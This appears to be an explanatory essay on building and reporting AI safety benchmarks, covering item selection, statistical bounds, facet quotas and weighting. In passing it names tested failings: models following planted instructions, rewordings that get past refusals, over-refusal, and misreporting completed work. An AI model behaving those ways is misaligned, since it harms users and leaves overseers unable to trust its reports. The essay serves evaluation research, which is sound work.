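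Adaptive testing reproduced the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard at 0.92 to 0.94 with about ten items. The error in the predicted scores was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. At 25 items it was only 4% to 21% lower, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

Spagliardi and colleagues tested adaptive selection on six safety benchmarks, ranking ten held-out models on each. They measured how many prompts it took for the adaptive ranking to reach a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from the full prompt set.

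| Benchmark | All prompts | Prompts used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | about 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On HarmBench, randomly selected prompts did slightly better than adaptively selected ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with seven categories, adaptive selection never reached 0.90 in the range tested, while random selection reached it with about 556 prompts.

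Random subsets catch up with selected ones as tests get longer, for two reasons. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating prompts, so a longer selected test soon has to include weaker ones. The full score is also a plain average over all prompts, so a random subset's average must approach it as the subset grows. An estimate that gives more weight to discriminating prompts need not approach the full score, because those prompts may differ in content from the rest. On SafetyBench, the item properties also came from only 19 models, which may have been too few.

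Both studies split their models at random, so close relatives of a held-out model could be among those used to choose the prompts. The results may be worse for a model from a new developer. Spagliardi and colleagues stress that an item's difficulty and discrimination describe it only relative to the models tested, so evaluators would have to recheck a short test as models change.

The savings from dropping prompts matter more when each item is a long agent task or people have to grade the responses. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to collect some 370,000 responses to SafetyBench and WMDP from 29 models, and at that price few evaluators need a shorter test.

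Some benchmarks are hard to shorten. *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford student project by Ramprasath, used 28 of 565 MMLU questions to produce a ranking that correlated above 0.95 with the full-set ranking. On the bias benchmark BBQ, 200 of 1,000 questions reached a correlation of only 0.63 when selected for information and 0.58 when chosen at random. Ramprasath attributes this to BBQ testing several kinds of bias. That is plausible, but noise would have the same effect. If all pairs of BBQ questions correlated equally, the figure for random questions would imply an alpha of only about 0.5 for the whole set. The difficulty of shortening BBQ therefore doesn't show that its questions cover varied content.

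### A shorter test of the same thing

All these studies judge a short test by how well it reproduces the full score. If the full score measures the wrong thing, a short test that reproduces it will too. For instance, HarmBench's total includes 100 copyright items that mostly reflect what a model has memorized, so a short test that reproduces the total perfectly will also partly reflect memorization.

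Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide a clearer example. They tried to reproduce seven averages from 25 adaptive items and did best (0.96) with the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and reversed OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards over-refusal. They also warn about averages whose parts conflict: "A more efficient estimate of an incoherent composite remains an incoherent composite."

A high correlation with the full score also leaves the short test's validity uncertain. Suppose that the full score correlates at 0.50 with the construct and the short test correlates at 0.94 with the full score. The short test's correlation with the construct could then be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.77. The short test could even be more valid than the full test if the dropped prompts measured the construct poorly, but the 0.94 correlation is not evidence of that.

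Short tests also lose information about which prompts a model fails. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that could not be distinguished by 40-item tests on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in a pair still got different results on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of those differences are noise, especially on TruthfulQA, but two models with equal scores may be dangerous in different situations.

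### Ranking models or clearing one

Rowley and Macpherson, in *Criterion-referenced Measurement*, describe a man whose dog keeps jumping over the back fence. To find out how high a new fence should be, he takes the dog to a testing agency, which processes its results with those of thousands of other dogs. A rank among those dogs would not help him, because he needs to know how high his own dog can jump.

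Educational testers call a test norm-referenced if it compares test-takers with one another, and criterion-referenced if it compares each one with a fixed standard. A safety leaderboard is norm-referenced, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a criterion-referenced test, because the safest model on a leaderboard may still be too dangerous to release.

James Popham and T. R. Husek argued in 1969 that the usual statistics for choosing items do not suit criterion-referenced tests. If a whole class has learned long division, every pupil should answer a question on it correctly. An examiner who removed the question because it no longer distinguished between pupils could not say whether next year's class had learned long division. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, notes that later researchers answered Popham and Husek's questions in different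 ways, partly because some stressed absolute standards and others precise descriptions of content.

If every model declines a plain request for bomb-making instructions, that prompt doesn't help rank them, and shortening a benchmark usually starts with deleting such prompts. An evaluator still needs the prompt to show that a model declines the request, and to detect whether a later version starts to comply after a change in its training. Six prompts can rank models on AIR-Bench 2024, but if each prompt belongs to one category, they would leave at least 308 of the benchmark's 314 risk categories untested.

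This doesn't justify keeping every prompt that all models pass. Woodson's *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests* argues that people who thought variance unnecessary were judging items by one sample of test-takers. An item may have no variance in that sample, but some of the test-takers it is meant for must be able to fail it. An evaluator could check this for a safety prompt by running it on a model modified not to refuse. If that model also passes, the prompt may be harmless or the scorer too lenient, and other models' passes are little evidence that they are safe.

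A criterion-referenced score also depends on how well the prompts represent a defined domain, such as all requests for help with poisoning someone. Linn argued in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* that even random sampling from a fully specified domain supports only an estimated range for the percentage of the domain that the test-taker would pass under identical conditions. Conclusions about how a model will behave in use need further evidence.

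Prompts selected for being informative are a poor sample for estimating a model's overall failure rate, because they tend to be ones that a model is about equally likely to pass or fail. A model might fail 40% of them but only 3% of the whole benchmark. An evaluator can use other models' results to estimate the overall rate from the selected prompts, but this assumes that the new model fails in much the same pattern as the others.

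### When 500 prompts count as 38

Suppose a model passes all 500 prompts in a benchmark of dangerous requests. If the prompts are independent draws from a domain where the model's true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures is (1 − f)^500. This chance is 5% when f is about 0.6%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%. For n independent prompts without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

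Now suppose that the developer wrote only 20 templates and made 25 variants of each by changing a name or a chemical. A model that passes one variant will probably pass the others, so the other 24 add less evidence than 24 new requests would. If results on variants of the same template correlate at r, and each template has m variants, the effective number of prompts is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

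With r at 0.5, this is 500 / 13, or about 38, and the rough upper bound rises from 0.6% to 7.8%. Other designs with the same correlation give:

| Templates | Variants of each | Prompts | Effective number | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 | 9.0% |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 38 | 7.8% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 40 | 7.6% |

Cutting the variants per template from 25 to five saves 400 prompts and raises the bound only from 7.8% to 9.0%. By this measure, evaluators can drop near-copies and lose very little evidence. Using those 400 prompts for 80 new templates with five variants each would lower the bound to 1.8%.

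The 7.8% is a cautious figure. The formula for the effective number describes the variance of an average, but the chance of seeing no failures also depends on how failure rates are distributed across templates. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because the model never fails on most templates and fails about half the time on the others. Testing 25 variants of one of those weaker templates would almost certainly produce a failure, and an exact calculation gives a bound of 7.5%. If failure rates vary more smoothly between templates (following a beta distribution), the bound is about 3.9%. Both bounds are several times the 0.6% an evaluator would report by treating every variant as independent.

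The evaluator can't estimate r from this model's own results, because a model that never fails provides no data on which failures tend to occur together. The estimate has to come from other models or earlier versions, and it may not apply to this one.

High correlations across models do not reduce the effective number of prompts the way near-copies do. Requests for phishing emails and for nerve agents may correlate strongly because some models refuse nearly everything and others comply with nearly everything. One of the two requests is then largely redundant for ranking models. But for a single model with a fixed tendency to refuse, failures on the two requests may be independent, and each response is then separate evidence about its failure rate. Near-copies reduce the effective number because their results stay linked even when the model's general tendency is known.

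### Clustered standard errors

When a model does fail some prompts, evaluators can estimate the effect of near-copies directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a method from the social sciences called clustered standard errors. It starts from the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds a term for questions that belong to the same group:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

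Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. The extra term is near zero when scores within groups are unrelated, and each group counts as one observation when the scores within it are identical.

Suppose a model fails 25 of the 500 prompts made from 20 templates, a failure rate of 5%. The ordinary standard error is 1.0 percentage point however the failures are distributed across templates. If all 25 are variants of a single template, the clustered standard error is 4.9 points, because the evaluator has in effect seen one failure in 20 templates.

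Miller found large differences on real capability tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so it was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones. Like MGSM, MultiJail repeats its prompts, which are harmful requests, in ten languages. Grouping mattered much less on RACE-H, another reading test, where the ratio was 1.10.

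The same reasoning applies to sending one prompt several times. Miller advises averaging the repeated answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because treating them as separate observations would overstate precision. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen for the test. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, even unlimited repetition reduces the variance by only two thirds.

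Clustered standard errors work poorly for very safe models and small numbers of templates. In the example with 25 failures, the usual 95% interval would run from −4.5% to 14.5%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no failures, both standard errors would be zero, which would imply certainty that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals of this type for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and the example has only 20 templates. Most of the evaluation literature has reported scores without any error bar, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations.

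Near-copies of a prompt are still useful for testing whether any wording gets past a model's refusals. An attacker can try many wordings, and Zhou and colleagues found that rewording requests turned some safe responses into unsafe ones. An evaluator who kept only one version of each request would underestimate that risk.

### What selection by discrimination leaves out

Choosing prompts by discrimination can also change what a test measures. *Item discrimination*, a paper on test construction, warns that very high discrimination can be a sign of bias. In Messick's example of a wordy science exam, the wordiest questions may best separate strong pupils from weak ones because strong pupils also tend to read better. A developer who prefers such questions, or gives them more weight, makes reading a larger part of the score. Similarly, in a safety benchmark scored by string matching, the most discriminating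 prompts might be those on which stricter models also use more stock refusal phrases.

Choosing prompts by information alone narrows a test's coverage more when one facet dominates the pool. Suppose an evaluator fits a single trait to 80 refusal prompts and 20 prompts with planted instructions, and the two facets correlate at 0.3 across models. The fitted trait will be mostly refusal. If refusal prompts have a discrimination of 1.3 on that trait, prompts with planted instructions might have only 0.4, even if they measure their own facet just as well. At matched difficulty, each refusal prompt then provides about ten times as much information (1.3² / 0.4²). A 25-item test chosen by information alone would probably contain no prompts with planted instructions. This narrowing is separate from the attenuation paradox, which can occur even when every prompt measures the right trait.

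Evaluators can limit the loss of evidence with quotas. They reserve a number of places for each facet, fit a separate trait to each, and choose the most informative prompts within it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have some evidence for this approach. Their separate test for truthfulness reproduced the TruthfulQA ranking at 0.73, but the figure fell to 0.60 when they spread the same number of items over one pooled test of all eight benchmarks. Part of the drop presumably comes from having fewer TruthfulQA items. Maia Polo and colleagues describe a simpler version, which draws an equal number of random questions from each subject.

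Spagliardi and colleagues tried difficulty quotas, taking prompts in turn from four difficulty bands. This raised the correlation with the full ranking from 0.68 to 0.84 with 68 SafetyBench prompts, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.84 with 20 SimpleSafetyTests prompts. Difficulty quotas do not ensure coverage of content, since an easy and a hard prompt may both be requests for a phishing email.

Even with a quota for each facet, a suite can include near-copies, which tend to get high discrimination values. An evaluator who reserves five places for planted instructions could fill them with five versions of one attack unless there is also a limit on prompts from the same template.

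## How should a safety suite be built and reported?

Quotas protect a suite's smaller facets, but someone first has to decide what the facets are and how many prompts each should get. Suppose a suite of 1,000 prompts has 800 direct harmful requests and 50 prompts for each of four other facets. The developer reports the share of all prompts that a model passes as a safety score.

| Facet | Prompts | Model A | Model B | Model C |
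|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 800 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Answering harmless requests | 50 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Resisting planted instructions | 50 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Protecting private data | 50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reporting truthfully on completed work | 50 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Published score | 1,000 | 0.932 | 0.914 | 0.901 |

Model A comes first, although it has the lowest score on every facet except refusal.

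### Write down the claim

The psychometrician Michael Kane argued in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that test developers should spell out the reasoning that leads from test answers to a decision, then check each step. For the invented suite, the steps would be roughly these:

- Scoring: a "pass" means that the model did what the facet requires.
- Generalization: the model would do about as well on other prompts of the same kinds.
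- Extrapolation: it behaves in real use as it does in the test.
- Decision: a score above some level is a good enough reason to deploy it.

Internal consistency supports only the generalization step, and only for prompts like those in the suite. Stewart and colleagues cite Kane and use a similar scheme, in which a "warrant" connects the data to the claim. They tested one warrant for HarmBench, that a single tendency to refuse underlies the score, and found that it failed.

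The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they cannot. "Model A refuses about 99% of direct requests like these" is a claim about a criterion. The developer has to show that the 800 prompts cover the relevant requests and that the result holds in other settings. "Model A is safe" is a claim about a construct, so the developer also needs evidence that the scores have the expected structure, agree with other measures of safety and differ from measures of other things.

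Salaudeen and colleagues argue against discarding a benchmark just because it doesn't support the broadest claim someone bases on it. The 800 refusal prompts may be good evidence about refusal, and the easiest way to fix this suite would be to rename it.

If the developer wants to keep the broad claim, the next step is to list its facets and exclusions in writing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends both, as well as measuring each part separately. For that study, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, found by screening 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". About 61% were described as measuring a composite of several abilities.

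Two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review's sample also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which matter a good deal in safety.

### Set quotas for content and format

If the developer wants to measure the five facets with equal precision and keeps the total at 1,000 prompts, each facet gets 200, spread over several formats.

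| Facet | Old | New | Formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 800 | 200 | Direct requests, long conversations, agent tasks |
| Answering harmless requests | 50 | 200 | Alarming wording, ordinary wording |
| Resisting planted instructions | 50 | 200 | Emails, web pages, files |
| Protecting private data | 50 | 200 | Chat, database searches, shared documents |
| Reporting truthfully on completed work | 50 | 200 | Tasks that succeed, fail or partly fail |

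A limit of five prompts per template would require at least 40 templates for each facet. Within each quota, Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling from a defined range of tasks. Only 17% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, while 27% chose some of their items for convenience and another 12% chose all of them that way.

The new quotas make scores on the weak part of the suite more precise. Model B's score of 0.84 on planted instructions has a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.92 with 50 independent prompts, which narrows to about 0.78 to 0.88 with 200.

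Using 200 refusal requests instead of 800 gives a looser bound on the failure rate. A model that passes 800 independent requests without a failure has a failure rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence, but passing 200 only shows that the rate is below about 1.5%. A developer who needs the stricter bound could keep the other 600 requests as a separate release test, outside the average.

### Check consistency within each facet

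An alpha for the whole suite would be almost useless here, because the developer could not tell from it whether the facets have anything in common. If prompts on the same facet correlate at 0.2 across models and prompts on different facets do not correlate at all, alpha for the original 1,000 prompts is 0.993. It rises only to 0.994 if prompts on different facets correlate at 0.06.

The suite's alpha can also hide an unreliable facet score. Suppose the 50 prompts on planted instructions have a mean correlation of only 0.02 with one another. Alpha for those prompts alone is 0.51, so about half of the variance in their score could be noise, but the suite's alpha still rounds to 0.99 because the 800 refusal prompts dominate it.

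The developer should report alpha, the mean correlation between prompts and the number of templates separately for each facet. Expanding the weak set to 200 prompts would raise its alpha to 0.80, but the developer should still look at the prompts if their mean correlation is 0.02. Models that resist instructions in emails may not resist them in web pages, in which case the facet should be split.

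The statistics for checks like these are not settled. *Large Language Model Benchmarks as Measurement Systems* (2026), by Stewart's co-author Preston Botter, lists eight open problems. Stewart and colleagues cite three of them as limits on their HarmBench audit. It is unclear how well item models recover the right values when few responses receive certain grades, or when many of the language models are related. Comparisons between small groups of models from different developers have similar problems. Stewart and colleagues used plain pass/fail scores partly because of these problems.

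### Ask what a new benchmark adds

Two colleagues propose additions to the suite. One has 200 new requests for help with scams, and the other has 200 tasks that test whether an agent forgets a safety instruction during a long session. Both sets of scores have a reliability of 0.90.

The developer can run the scam and memory benchmarks on the existing pool of models and check how well the five facet scores predict the new scores. If they explain 85% of the variance in the scam scores, only 5% of that variance is both reliable and new. If they explain 25% of the variance in the memory scores, 65% is reliable and new. The memory benchmark would then be the better addition for comparing models.

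The developer should test the predictions on models not used to fit them, preferably from other companies. Even then, noise in the existing facet scores makes a new benchmark look more distinctive than it is. The new 65% could also come from a quirk of the scorer, so the developer should check that a second measure of forgetting agrees with the first. Bean and colleagues found that only 35% of papers compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject.

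### Vary the scorer, and give it something to detect

Rankings can depend on the scorer, so the developer should grade the same responses with at least two scorers and report where the results differ. Suppose a second scorer lowers Model C's privacy score from 0.98 to 0.84 and changes nothing else. With equal weights for the five facets, Model C's average drops from 0.904 to 0.876, below Model B's 0.896.

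Two judges can agree and both be wrong, and often there is no trusted set of answers to check them against. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When No Benchmark Exists*, for a Norwegian public agency choosing between language models. Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses an auditor model to question the model under test over several turns and a judge model to grade the severity of any failure. Without correct answers to check against, they require the scores to meet three conditions.

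A safety suite's scores must separate a normal model from a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. With reliable judges and auditors, a random run of the normal model had at least a 0.89 probability of outscoring a random run of the altered copy. The model under test must also affect the scores more than the judge or the auditor does. The model's partial η² (the share of variance a factor explains after setting aside the other factors' effects) was 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge.

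Finally, the scores must be stable over repeated runs. For normal models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, and a nine-run average by 0.9. The 0.9 figure understates the variation, because those nine runs are also in the ten-run average. The spread of single runs implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for a ten-run average on the eight scenarios used.

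The choice of judge mattered most for severe failures. The smallest judge gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. Two larger judges did so for about 10% of these cases, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it graded them again. A strong auditor pushed every normal model towards failure, which nearly erased the differences between them.

These checks are useful but incomplete, as Gautam and colleagues acknowledge. Removing a model's refusals tests whether the scores respond to refusal, so the original suite, with its 800 harmful requests, would probably pass this test easily. A developer who claims to measure five facets needs a contrast for each facet, such as a copy of the model trained to follow planted instructions.

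### Publish the profile, then the weights

Refusal has 80% of the weight in the published score only because 80% of the prompts happen to test it. The table shows the effect of changing that weight and dividing the rest equally among the other four facets.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on refusal | 0.932 | 0.914 | 0.901 |
| 60% on refusal | 0.874 | 0.908 | 0.902 |
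| 20% on refusal (equal weights) | 0.758 | 0.896 | 0.904 |
| Lowest facet | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Model A leads only if refusal has more than 73% of the weight. Model B leads if refusal has between 43% and 73%, and Model C leads if it has less than 43%. With the original 1,000 prompts and equal weights, Model B's lead over Model A is 0.138 with a standard error of about 0.03, but Model C's lead over Model B is only 0.008 with a standard error of 0.023. A reader who prefers equal weights can therefore reject Model A but can't choose between Models B and C.

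A suite that weights its facets should state the purpose of the weights. A company that wants a model to read its email might put half the weight on planted instructions and split the rest equally among the other facets. Model B would then score 0.875 and Model C 0.828. If attackers can pick the weakest facet, each model's lowest facet score is a better guide than the weighted average, and Model B is again the better choice.

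The profile should also report severity. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of safety benchmarks score safety only as pass or fail, which counts a rude joke and a working recipe for a poison as equal failures. Gautam and colleagues report the rate of critical failures separately in their Norwegian comparison of two models, Borealis and Gemma 3. Among the larger versions, with 27 billion parameters each, Borealis scored 6.0 points higher overall and had fewer critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%). On the Norwegian-language scenarios, however, Borealis had more critical failures even though the two scored about the same. Borealis also averaged only 43.7 out of 100 overall, so calling it "the safer model" would have misled an agency deciding whether to use either.

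Publishing results for each item lets readers apply their own weights and repeat the checks. Jiang and colleagues argue for this and have started a public repository, OpenEval. They also cite the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, under which developers who interpret a single total as meaningful should provide evidence about the test's internal structure. For a safety average whose facets need not correlate, the equivalent is to explain why the weights are reasonable.

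### Current practice

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes AILuminate, one of the more developed safety suites. Version 1.0 (2025) covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to specialized advice, and gives each system one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. Its developers acknowledge the uncertainty of their automated scoring and the limits of testing single exchanges. The 12 categories broaden the range of topics, but they mostly test how a system responds to prompts meant to draw out harmful content, so most would belong under refusal in the invented suite.

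Some release documents from AI companies rely on BBQ alone for bias, whereas Anthropic's auditing tool Petri comes closer to a profile, with 38 separate dimensions by default. According to Gautam and colleagues, Petri's developers caution that its scores are more informative for comparing models than as absolute levels. Users choose which dimensions to combine, so two teams can get different totals from the same conversations.

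Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks before settling what makes one adequate. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model as a systemic risk, which brings extra obligations for its developer. Article 51 requires "appropriate" tools but sets no standard for coverage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre identified nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including failures of construct validity.

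*Evaluation Cards* (2026) condensed 730 recommended practices from 52 studies into a framework for designing, running, maintaining and reporting evaluations. It left out the testing of AI agents, where practices are still new, so it helps least with some of the facets that chat-based suites omit. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that a group called Evals-Consensus had launched its first consensus guidance, developed with the Delphi method (repeated rounds of expert questionnaires). Developers do not have to follow this guidance.

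### Objections

All this costs more than writing another batch of harmful requests. The invented suite needs 600 new prompts, some of them agent tasks with working software, and a second scorer makes grading more expensive. Repeated runs also add to the cost. The Norwegian comparison ran 36 scenarios ten times each, which meant 360 conversations for each model. Dropping 600 refusal prompts offsets part of the expense, and Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-sampled dataset can be more valid than a large one. A small nonprofit may still be able to afford only one facet, in which case it can limit its claim to that facet.

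A second objection is that changing a suite breaks comparisons over time. Model A's score would fall from 0.932 to about 0.758 under equal weights, and a reader who saw only those two scores might think the model had become less safe. The developer can avoid this by scoring the same models on both versions for one release and publishing both sets of results. It can also keep some prompts unchanged between versions, with some of those held privately so that they don't leak into training data.

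But keeping a suite fixed does not guarantee fair comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, Jiang and colleagues report that RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT by 2023, but researchers were still using it after 2024. Those later scores were comparable with earlier ones but gave little evidence of which model was safer.

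People will also disagree about the facets. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks measure normative concepts that depend on context, which makes reliable labels harder to achieve than for capability tests. A school and a security company may reasonably disagree about whether a model should explain how malware works. Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, propose a framework that separates the broad concept, its explicit definition, the measuring instrument and the resulting measurements. A parent or a nurse can then argue about the definition of safety without understanding the scoring code. The thresholds of 43% and 73% can also narrow the argument. Two people who give refusal 50% and 70% of the weight, and split the rest equally, would still choose the same model.

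The hardest objection to reporting a profile of scores is that people want one number. A buyer has to pick one model, and few buyers will read five scores with intervals for each candidate. A profile also makes it easier than a fixed average does for companies to advertise whichever facet suits them. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can be good enough for some purposes. The developer of the invented suite could therefore keep a headline score if it fixes the weights before seeing the results, explains them, and prints the lowest facet score next to the average. Model A's headline would still be short: "0.76 overall, 0.60 on planted instructions".
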